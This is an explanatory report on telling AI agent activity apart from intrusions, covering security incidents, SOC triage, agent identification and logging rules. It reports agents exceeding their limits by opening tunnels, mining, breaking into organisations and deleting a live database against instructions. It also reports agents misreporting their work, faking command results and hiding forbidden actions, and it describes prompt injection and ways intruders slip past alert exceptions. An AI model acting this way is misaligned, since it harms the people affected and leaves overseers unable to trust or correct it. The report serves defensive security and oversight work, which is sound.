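The team first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, suspecting a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system data and the records of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the calls responsible. The agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used the team's processors for mining, although it had not been prompted to do either.

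A single match in time would have been weak evidence. If episodes of this kind take up a tenth of the day, one alert in ten will fall inside one by chance, but five unrelated alerts will all do so only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). Alerts from a single burst are related, so the later recurrences were stronger evidence than the size of the first burst. The tool calls in the model's logs were stronger still, because they recorded what the agent had done at those times.

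Neither record would have been enough alone. An intruder on the training servers could have produced the same firewall alerts, and the training logs contained the answer for some time before anyone had a reason to look. The paper gives only a brief account of the episode and doesn't report how long the team took to find the answer.

The ROME team first suspected an intruder. OpenAI's responders made the opposite mistake on June 27, 2026, when they recognised the company's own agent and let it carry on. Suspecting an intruder probably delayed the ROME team, but that error is safer than letting an agent continue.

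### What a model provider's logs add

Intruders sometimes use an agent as their tool. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the Chinese state sponsored it. The attackers chose roughly 30 targets and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each campaign. Over the ten days after the detection, Anthropic worked out how far the operation reached, closed accounts and notified victims.

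A victim of such an attack can record logins, scans and file copies, and may be able to tell from their speed and pattern that an agent is at work. In July 2026, Hugging Face determined that an agent was at work without learning whose it was.

Anthropic could see much more because its logs contained the operators' instructions, including their claim that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic could also use the logs to connect attacks on separate organisations, each of which could see only its own part, and to distinguish the steps people had ordered from those the agent had chosen.

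Those instructions are the main difference between GTG-1002 and the Medicare case. The provider's records show people selecting targets for espionage in GTG-1002, while in the Medicare case they show an agent going much too far to answer a question about skin medicines. The two incidents could leave nearly the same traces on the victim's systems, even though the first requires a response to a hostile state and the second a call to OpenAI.

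The provider's records have gaps too, and the victim can fill some of them. Anthropic couldn't tell from a prompt alone whether a target had agreed to a security test, but the target would know. Anthropic also says Claude overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. To find out whether a login succeeded, an investigator should check the log of the system that accepted or refused it.

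Often the provider has no records of an attack. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no prompts with any provider, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep theirs. Where records exist, the victim depends on the provider to search them and share what it finds. Anthropic's public report on GTG-1002 left out the network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations would need to search their own logs. Readers also have to take the report's attribution to China largely on trust, although it may well be right.

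### A file missing from Copilot's audit log

In all the cases above, somebody eventually found a record of what the agent did. But a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches and summarises a company's documents, left part of the record out of the audit log. Microsoft writes that log on its own servers, a good place by the standards of the earlier sections because neither the user nor the assistant can edit it there.

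Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, described a fault in Copilot's audit log in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). Copilot normally logged which file it had summarized. If the user asked it not to link to the file, it still gave the summary, but the log entry didn't name the file. Korman pointed out that an employee about to leave a company could have read confidential documents this way without the usual trace. A user could also have caused the gap by accident.

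Korman reported the problem to Microsoft in July 2025. Microsoft fixed it in August and rated it "important", one step below its highest rating. Korman says Microsoft told him it wouldn't issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers, because the fix reached everyone automatically and the problem wasn't rated critical.

This policy makes sense for flaws that stop doing harm once fixed, but a gap in an audit log does harm for as long as anyone relies on the old entries. An investigator who examines a leak from July 2025 may find no record of Copilot reading the document and wrongly rule out Copilot. Korman adds that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had described the same problem in 2024. About a year of entries may therefore be unreliable, and customers who never heard of the fault have no reason to doubt them.

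Signatures and hash chains wouldn't have helped, since nobody altered the entries after Microsoft wrote them. Regular tests would have had a better chance of exposing the problem. An organisation can ask its agent to read a marked file in several ways and check each time that the file's name appears in the log.

### When an agent describes its own actions

People who lack an independent record of what an agent did may ask the agent itself. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, did so in July 2025 while building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held details of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told it to change nothing without his permission.

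When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted deleting the data, so he had little difficulty establishing who was responsible. But it also told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin also said the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people and misreported test results.

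The agent also explained the deletion, writing that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, and the explanation may be unrelated to what led to the deletion. The agent's admission of the deletion was more useful because Lemkin could check it against the empty database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate developers' test databases from live ones. This makes another deletion less likely but doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate. For an accurate record, a customer would need a log of database commands that the agent can't write to.

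Lemkin's case could be error rather than concealment, since models often state falsehoods confidently. But Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview that in rare cases early versions took forbidden actions and appeared to hide them.

### How cases come to light

All of these cases are public because someone discovered them and then disclosed them, usually by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

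Companies have used that discretion to stay silent. CTech recounts that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in 2026 and used it as a base for cheating in tests, and that OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks before Reuters made it public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, OpenAI said in its defence that the case resembled examples of misalignment it had already published, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Both points may be fair, but they mean that the number of published cases depends partly on how companies classify what they find.

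The missing cases also make attribution look faster than it is. Suppose ten agents break into ten organisations, and investigators trace six of them, after 5, 9, 20, 54, 80 and 120 days. The median for those six is 37 days. It leaves out the other four, which nobody has traced yet. If each of those takes more than 120 days to trace, the median for all ten will be 100 days.

Several cases also arose in conditions that an ordinary company wouldn't create. The Medicare agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the full set of safeguards, and Anthropic's and Google's models were taking security tests. But some of the tasks were ordinary. The Medicare agent was looking up a statistic, and Lemkin was a paying customer building an app.

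The bias may go the other way for speed, making attribution look faster than it usually is. AI developers keep transcripts of their tests and have staff who can search them, which is how OpenAI found a break-in that its victim had missed. A company that runs a coding agent on its employees' laptops may have no transcripts to search.

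## How security teams separate agent activity from an intrusion

A SOC analyst has minutes or hours to decide whether the activity behind a new alert comes from one of her organisation's own agents, and she has to choose how to respond in the meantime. She can't search old agent runs for weeks, as OpenAI did. Security teams have long faced a smaller version of this problem during authorised attack exercises, in which an organisation hires testers to break into its systems. Some of the methods security teams use in these exercises also work for agents, but agents run all the time, in large numbers and without a fixed plan.

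### How defenders handle authorised attacks

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. The Bank of England has had a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. In both, a few people inside the firm know about the test, but the SOC does not.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls the people who know about a test the control team and recommends keeping their number as small as possible. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a similar group, usually with one expert for each system under test. Its members are at the top of the chain through which staff escalate security incidents. A firm that tells its defenders about a TIBER-EU test may not get its certificate. The Bank of England treats telling the security operations centre (SOC) as manipulation,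 which the testers must report to the regulator.

Defenders who detect the testers therefore treat them as real attackers and escalate the incident until it reaches someone senior who knows about the test. That person handles deconfliction and can check whether the activity belongs to the testers. The control team steps in only if the response would do unwanted damage or bring in outsiders, such as when the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or call the police. The team's leader then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible.

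Testers commonly make this check easier by registering the network addresses they will attack from, agreeing on hours and keeping a timed log of their steps. When someone asks whether an action was theirs, they can check the log instead of relying on memory. For use of the log after the test, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching all the firm's logs for each of the testers' steps, to find attacks that a system recorded but nobody detected.

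The control team guidance has no separate rule for when no answer comes. One is hardly necessary, because defenders already treat the activity as a real attack and keep responding until someone who knows it isn't one stops them. Air forces have the same problem with radar transponders, since a correct reply identifies a friendly aircraft but silence could mean an enemy or a broken transponder.

A control team that recognises its testers still has to check that they are keeping to the agreement. The ECB (2025) wants contracts to forbid testers from certain acts, such as destroying equipment without permission or adding systems outside the agreed scope. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage.

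### What changes when the activity comes from agents

SOCs can copy much of this by registering their agents, naming a person responsible for each one, and treating suspicious activity as hostile until someone accounts for it. They don't need the secrecy, which exists to test the defenders. Analysts should know which agents the organisation runs and what those agents are allowed to do.

Agents are harder to keep track of than testers simulating an attack. The ECB expects the leader of a control team to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on a test during the 14 to 15 weeks of simulated attack, or 140 to 450 hours in total. Nobody could follow agents that closely at Uber, which has more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Agreeing on hours of activity is also little help when an agent runs day and night. Testers agree on their scenarios in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step after seeing the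 result of the last, so an organisation can register an agent's identity, machine and permissions but not what it will do.

Asking users whether suspicious activity is theirs has also become less reliable. Fishbein points out that users often don't know what their agents have done. Before agents, if a user knew nothing about suspicious activity on her machine, an attacker had probably taken over the machine. Now the developer may honestly deny opening the credential store because her agent opened it, so the analyst has to check a record as well as ask her.

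### Making agents recognisable in advance

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Organisations should deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. For a SOC, each entry also needs to list the agent's owner, the machines it may use, its permitted tasks and a phone number that someone answers at night. If the agent has its own identity, an analyst can use the account field in an alert to look up its entry.

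If agents can reach the internet only through one dedicated gateway, the SOC can recognize their connections by the gateway's address, just as it recognizes testers by the addresses they register. Agent traffic from any other address suggests a bypass or a misconfiguration. The SOC can also cut off every agent at the gateway without disconnecting staff.

Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, which restricts what they can reach and separates their activity from the user's. The developer's saved passwords, for example, would be outside the container or virtual machine. The separation is weaker if she shares her folders with the virtual machine, because the laptop's own records may then show only the virtual machine's service opening her files.

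The agent's log should reach the SOC while the agent works, and analysts should be able to search it alongside EDR alerts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In their example, the approval step would have given someone a chance to stop the patching agent from clearing the firewall logs.

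With these measures in place, a SOC can more safely silence some alerts by adding exceptions, which stop a rule from raising an alert when certain conditions hold. Exceptions are suitable for a rule that misidentifies harmless activity, such as the ransomware rule that the official Claude installer triggers, but not for the rule against decrypting browser passwords, which correctly detects a risky act.

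A narrow exception is limited to one rule, one program, specific machines and an exact behaviour. It silences the alert, but the activity is still recorded and any block still applies. For the installer, the exception could cover that ransomware rule for 90 days, only for files validly signed by Anthropic. An exception for anything a coding agent starts would be far too broad.

Exceptions should expire because a new add-on can change how a familiar agent behaves, and the project that needed the exception may end. Renewing 50 exceptions every 90 days takes about 200 reviews a year, or roughly 33 hours at ten minutes per review.

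### A triage procedure

The procedure below combines the practice of attack exercises with advice from Fishbein, Sophos and ASD's ACSC. It also uses questions from a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) on detecting agents that carry out cyber attacks. They want defenders to be able to tell whether an agent or a person is acting, whether an agent is within its authorised boundaries, whether its behaviour is malicious and on whose authority it acts. None of these sources sets out the procedure in this form or has tested it on real alerts.

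The analyst first checks whether the activity could do serious harm while she investigates, and if so, she stops it. Then she asks four questions:

1. Is an agent in the process or identity trail? She looks for an agent's program among the parents of the suspicious process, and for an agent's account or key in the log.
2. Does an independently made record match the action? She compares the alert with the harness log, using the process number and time. A match identifies the run.
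3. Was the action within the task? She compares it with the prompt, the agent's permissions and any approvals.
4. Had the agent read untrusted content, or could someone have stolen its credentials? She checks which web pages, messages and outside files it read before it acted, and whether anyone used its key from an unfamiliar machine.

Answering the first question sometimes resolves most of an alert. Fishbein describes a case in which a rule flagged a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control a machine. The process tree began with a signed program belonging to OpenAI's Codex. The command was in plain text and only looked for a free port on the same machine and started a Python script from the project folder.

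Activity may lack a record for an innocent reason, such as a failed recorder. Until the analyst confirms such a reason, she should treat the activity as hostile, as defenders do in an exercise.

The third question can be impossible to answer from the records. Sophos found the code editor Cursor writing a script into the Windows startup folder, which holds programs that run when the user logs in. The file's name suggested a connection with the application EZConvert, but Sophos couldn't confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents. An analyst would have to ask the user or find the prompt.

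The fourth question matters even if the action fits the task. An agent that has to send a test report somewhere may take the address from a web page that an attacker wrote.

The alert about the developer's credential store can end in four ways, depending on the other records.

| Outcome | What the records show | What the SOC does |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent, in scope | The gateway's record matches the process. The developer asked the agent to use a saved test login, and the required approval is on file | Closes the alert and suggests a separate test account |
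| Own agent, out of scope | The record matches, but the permission covered only project files and tests, and nobody approved more | Stops the run, changes the exposed password and tightens the permissions |
| Agent manipulated or impersonated | The project file contained an instruction to collect passwords, or someone used the agent's key from another machine | Treats the case as an intrusion, replaces credentials and searches for the same file or key elsewhere |
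| Intruder | No agent run matches, and the script descends from a remote-access program that nobody at the company installed | Isolates the laptop and starts its incident response |

The analyst may not be able to tell whether the agent misjudged its task or was manipulated, because the records don't show why it acted. If she finds a suspicious instruction, she should assume manipulation, because a planted file may have reached the agents of forty colleagues, while a misjudgment would have exposed only one password. An impersonated agent and an ordinary intruder call for almost the same response, so she can distinguish them later.

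### "Ours" is not the same as "safe"

In two of the four outcomes, an analyst could truthfully say "it's our agent" about harmful activity. OpenAI's responders did so on June 27, 2026, and let the run continue. Attribution helps a SOC decide whom to call and how widely to search, but it doesn't reduce the risk from an exposed password. A SOC should therefore contain harmful activity before attributing it.

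Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this order with an invented hospital agent that submits insurance claims. The agent begins asking the insurer for a patient's past records, which its permission doesn't cover. Without knowing why, the insurer immediately blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital, where staff discover that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

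The argument against containment is that it interrupts work, usually unnecessarily. Fishbein warns that if analysts treat all agent activity as a possible break-in, false positives will wear them out and they may miss the serious exposures. That is a good objection to containing all agent activity, but a weaker one to containing activity that is harmful whether an agent or an intruder is behind it.

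As a rough guide, containment is worthwhile if pL > C, where p is the probability that the activity is harmful, L is the loss that would result from waiting and C is the cost of the interruption. Take a hypothetical cost of $50 of a developer's time per interruption. About 0.02% of Intezer's AI-related alerts were real attacks, so stopping the agent every time would be worthwhile against attacks only if waiting cost an average of more than $250,000 per attack ($50 ÷ 0.0002). For the ClickFix rule, 63% of alerts weren't benign, so the threshold falls to about $79 per non-benign alert ($50 ÷ 0.63), though many of those alerts were exposures whose cost is hard to estimate. The thresholds are so far apart that a SOC should decide rule by rule whether to stop the agent.

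A SOC can also limit the disruption by choosing the mildest step that stops the harm. It can block a single action, pause the run, withdraw the agent's key or isolate the machine. Blocking one action may not be enough, since an agent may try another route, as Codex did when it couldn't download Python. Pausing the run is often a good compromise because it stops further attempts and preserves the agent's working state for investigators.

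Stopping an agent can do more damage than letting it finish, for example when it is halfway through moving a customer database. The ECB gives the shutdown of critical servers by well-intentioned defenders as an example of an escalation that has got out of control. The registry should therefore state whether each agent can be stopped safely at any moment and, if not, whom to call first.

Containment also takes up analysts' time, because each interrupted developer will want her agent back. Many SOCs have little time to spare. Tariq and colleagues, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, found that SOCs receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed.

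AI could do part of the triage. In a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45% to 61% faster, and more accurately. But an attacker could plant an instruction in the logs the AI reads and cause it to close an alert. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that a triage system might reduce the number of alerts but make detection less accurate. In a simulated exercise they describe, analysts first reviewed everything the AI produced, and let it handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable.

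### How intruders can use exceptions and labels

An intruder who knows what a SOC ignores can try to look like it. How hard this is depends on what the exception checks.

| What the exception checks | How an intruder could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The program's name | Give another program the same name |
| The program's folder | Save another program there |
| The maker's signature | Run the genuine program with harmful instructions |
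| The parent process | Start the command through the agent |
| The agent's key | Steal the key, or work from the agent's machine |

A signature or key is much harder to fake than a name, but it doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a genuine agent. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, attackers used malicious prompts to make their victims' agents help steal credentials. Exempting those agents from security alerts could have hidden the theft.

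Baselines of normal behaviour have a similar weakness. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that when an attacker uses a trusted agent's identity, systems tuned to normal behaviour may not detect the attacker until someone confirms an anomaly.

A SOC can limit the damage by counting how often each exception applies. If an exception that normally silences ten alerts a day silences 200, someone should review those alerts. The SOC should also keep its list of exceptions where neither agents nor ordinary users can read or edit it. It can use its next authorised attack exercise to check whether testers can use an exception to avoid detection.

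### Recognising agents by behaviour

Researchers have also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour, which would help when an agent has no label or a false one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. The group set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks, and added two tests. The first used hidden text telling the visitor to run an unusual command, which a language model might obey but a person or a simple script would almost certainly ignore. The second measured response time, because agents reply much faster than people.

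By early 2026, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. The researchers identified 14 possible agents, and both tests confirmed three of them. Even if those three are correct, the other 11 may not have been agents. Nobody knows how many agents the tests missed, since an agent could ignore the hidden text and its operator could slow it down. The honeypot attracted mostly opportunistic scanning, so the low count doesn't show how common agents are in attacks on valuable targets.

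Error rates matter a lot when agents are this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of non-agent attempts as agents would have raised about 210,000 false alarms in 21 million attempts. Inside a company with thousands of agent sessions a day, the same detector would be more useful for finding agents, but it wouldn't show which of them were doing harm.

Canale and Soulis also met that limit when rules based on processes and connections flagged every ordinary program that behaved like an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite early research suggesting that attacking agents leave some recognisable patterns, but they expect the patterns to be hard to establish and short-lived. They give the example of PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour. A SOC that learned to recognise one version might have to start again an hour later.

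Decoys inside the organisation may be more useful because they test whether an agent stays in scope, rather than whether it is an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing fake files or credentials outside every agent's permitted area. They expect almost no false positives, because no legitimate user has a reason to touch the decoys.

That estimate seems optimistic for coding agents. Elastic found that agents constantly read the settings files where developers keep passwords, and an agent that searches a whole folder will read any decoy in it. Trying to log in with a fake password is much stronger evidence than reading it. A decoy also can't show who triggered it. In the largest study of honeypots, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers interacted with the decoys, even when the researchers had warned them that decoys were present. A decoy alert is a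 good reason to contain the activity, but the analyst still has to work through the four questions.

Planting hidden instructions, as Palisade did, is riskier on a company's own network. The company's agents might obey them too.

### When the agent belongs to another organisation

A SOC can't look up someone else's agent in its own registry. If an unfamiliar agent signs in to a website or probes a server, the analyst needs to find out who runs it and how to reach them.

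Agents can sign their web requests so that websites can check where the requests came from. Under Web Bot Auth, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe as a protocol of the network company Cloudflare, an operator publishes a public key and its agents sign requests with the matching private key. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that this identifies the organisation an agent represents, not the individual agent. A website would learn that a request came from OpenAI, for example, but OpenAI would still need its own logs to find the run that sent it.

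Some operators publish the network addresses their agents use, which is simpler. A listed address is evidence that a visitor is that operator's agent. Agents can also send requests through other companies' services, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, so an unlisted address doesn't rule out that operator's agent. Neither an address nor a signature shows that the agent is behaving as its operator intended.

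The analyst then needs someone to contact. This should be a team that responds at any hour, because in the Services Australia case an email waited about 35 hours in a tip-off inbox. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an agent's identifier to be able to name its developer, its host and whoever authorised it. They also propose a standard format for alerts about agents, and an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share what they know.

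Pooling matters because attackers can divide a job among several models. When Jones and colleagues, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, tried to generate malicious code this way, combining two models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. Each provider sees only part of such an attack, and that part may look harmless. A provider asked whether the activity came from its model could honestly fail to recognise it.

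All these measures require the operator to cooperate. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines has no reason to sign requests, publish addresses or answer calls. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most such agents to have no identifier. They also expect identification to work poorly for agents that use an ordinary browser, because their traffic may look the same as a person's.

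If enough honest operators take part, however, a missing signature becomes informative. In a hypothetical 1,000 visits by agents, 10 are malicious and unsigned. If 10% of the honest visits are signed, 891 honest visits are unsigned, and only 1.1% of all unsigned visits are malicious. If 95% of the honest visits are signed, about 50 are unsigned, and the malicious share rises to about 17%. A website could reasonably examine those 60 or so unsigned visits more closely, though about five out of six would be harmless. Visits by an attacker who used a stolen key or hijacked a participating agent would be signed, so this check would miss them.

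## What laws, guidance and developers' plans require before agents get more autonomy

Very little of what governments and AI companies have published about agent logs is legally binding. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies, gives more specific advice, but following it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have set conditions on their own work since the incidents of 2026, and they can revise those conditions at any time.

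### The EU's logging duties

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk mainly in two cases. One is a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The other is a safety function in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. A coding agent that fixes web pages on a developer's laptop normally fits neither description, so the Act's logging articles wouldn't apply to it. An agent that ranks job applications would probably fall under Annex III.

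Article 12 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must build a high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of the job-application agent would have to judge whether a prompt, an approval or a delegation chain counts as relevant.

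Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months would sometimes be too short a time to keep logs. OpenAI's August 2026 search of old runs now reaches back to November 2025. If an agent had broken into a website that November, the owner could have deleted the site's log in May and had nothing left to compare with OpenAI's records. By contrast, the Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years.

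The phrase "under their control" matters for agents because the records of one run are often split between companies. A deployer may hold the operating-system records while the agent's provider holds the prompts. Each must keep the records it holds, but these articles don't require a common identifier that would let an investigator link them.

None of the three articles mentions tampering. A provider could comply by logging to a plain text file that the agent can edit, as long as the system records the relevant events and somebody keeps the file. The Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures or a copy held by a third party. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, though, and a regulator might argue that this extends to their logs.

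The EU has also postponed these duties, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Once they apply, a provider or deployer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

### Standards that are still in preparation

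Formal standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. In 2025, national standards bodies were considering a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems. Drafts can change, so organisations should check its current stage before building on it. Even a finished ISO standard is voluntary, and following it creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU has adopted it as a European standard for that purpose and published the reference in its Official Journal.

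In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It asked for comments on how to log agents' actions so that nobody can tamper with the record, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. Both questions matter to a SOC, but the paper only proposes a project and imposes no duties.

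Scientists and AI companies who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability and traceable identity among ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. They acknowledged that some of the principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and that multi-agent systems are still a research problem.

### What the six agencies recommend

CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies among the six, describes the May 2026 guidance as recommendations. Five of the recommendations directly concern attribution and whether an organisation is ready to give an agent more freedom.

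| Recommendation | What the agencies leave open |
|---|---|
| Give each agent a distinct cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates | Whether each run needs its own identity too |
| Isolate agents so that they have no write access to logs | Who else may change or delete the logs |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them | Who reviews them, and how fast |
| Use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs | How independent the systems must be |
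| Increase autonomy in stages | What result justifies the next stage |

Isolating agents from the logs is the hardest of these to achieve on a laptop, where a coding agent usually runs under the developer's own account.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to evaluate agents continuously to decide when to widen or withdraw their access. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation outside what people have approved should carry an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and a person as well before a high-stakes one.

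OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

The agencies recommend all these measures but report no tests of them. They also set no numerical thresholds, such as what share of actions a log should capture or how quickly a team should trace an action. They concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. This weakens their advice on staged autonomy, which relies on evaluation to decide when an agent is ready for the next stage. As a fallback, they advise assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and favouring tasks whose effects people can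 reverse.

### OpenAI's conditions

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it plans a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems, more sensors on individual machines, and decoys to catch agents that stray. It also promised tools to stop evaluations by type of task or agent, and a protocol for who may order a pause and who must approve a restart. The protocol is meant to fix a weakness in the June 27 response, when the findings never reached the leaders responsible.

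Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. Staff paged about a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour after the monitoring first detected it, even if everyone met the targets. At five actions a minute, roughly the average on the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agent could take 300 actions in that hour.

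Whether the rule would have stopped the June 27 run depends on what counts as a false positive. Responders had traced a port sweep to an evaluation. Under a strict reading, the alert was correct because the sweep was real, and they should have paused the run. But a tired responder might dismiss it as a false positive because the evaluation was a hacking test. The rule would be safer if it required staff to show that the activity was within the agent's task.

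OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) tied the work on these safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The 30-minute rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later all use of Astra with tools.

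On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines, which it describes as initial, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

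### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports what the company did after its models broke into three organisations during tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before resuming its own cyber evaluations, it added a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

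Blocking first avoids the hour that an agent might have under OpenAI's rule, but only for actions that the classifier recognises. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the configuration each time.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the test begins.
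- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end the exercise if it leaves its scope.

The written scope would especially help investigators, who could compare each action with it instead of guessing what the testers meant. But the practices don't specify who keeps the logs, for how long, or how to protect them from alteration. OpenAI's plan of action also doesn't cover how to prove that a log is unaltered, although the company's agents had faked command results in some of the transcripts that outsiders later reviewed.

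Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. The same kind of mistake could make OpenAI's 30-minute rule ineffective.

### What the companies have carried out, and who has checked

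OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an update published on November 18, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also says the company has introduced safety cases. A Japanese news report on the update, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If so, most of the time allowed by the 30-minute rule goes to noticing a problem and deciding to act, and faster shutdown tools will do little to shorten the response.

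| Commitment | Status, according to the company | Outside check it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor models that use tools | Covers all internal deployments by November | None |
| OpenAI: stop workloads quickly | In development in August, 35 seconds by November | None |
| OpenAI: safety cases for training | Guidelines in September, introduced by November | None |
| Anthropic: block escapes in real time | In use by August 31 | None yet, METR review planned |
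| Anthropic: practices for outside testers | Outside evaluations resumed with them in place | None yet, METR review planned |

OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as reviewers of its decisions. The committee may be more independent than the staff who build the models, but it is still part of the same organisation. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour in July, so their review can't show whether the safeguards added afterwards work.

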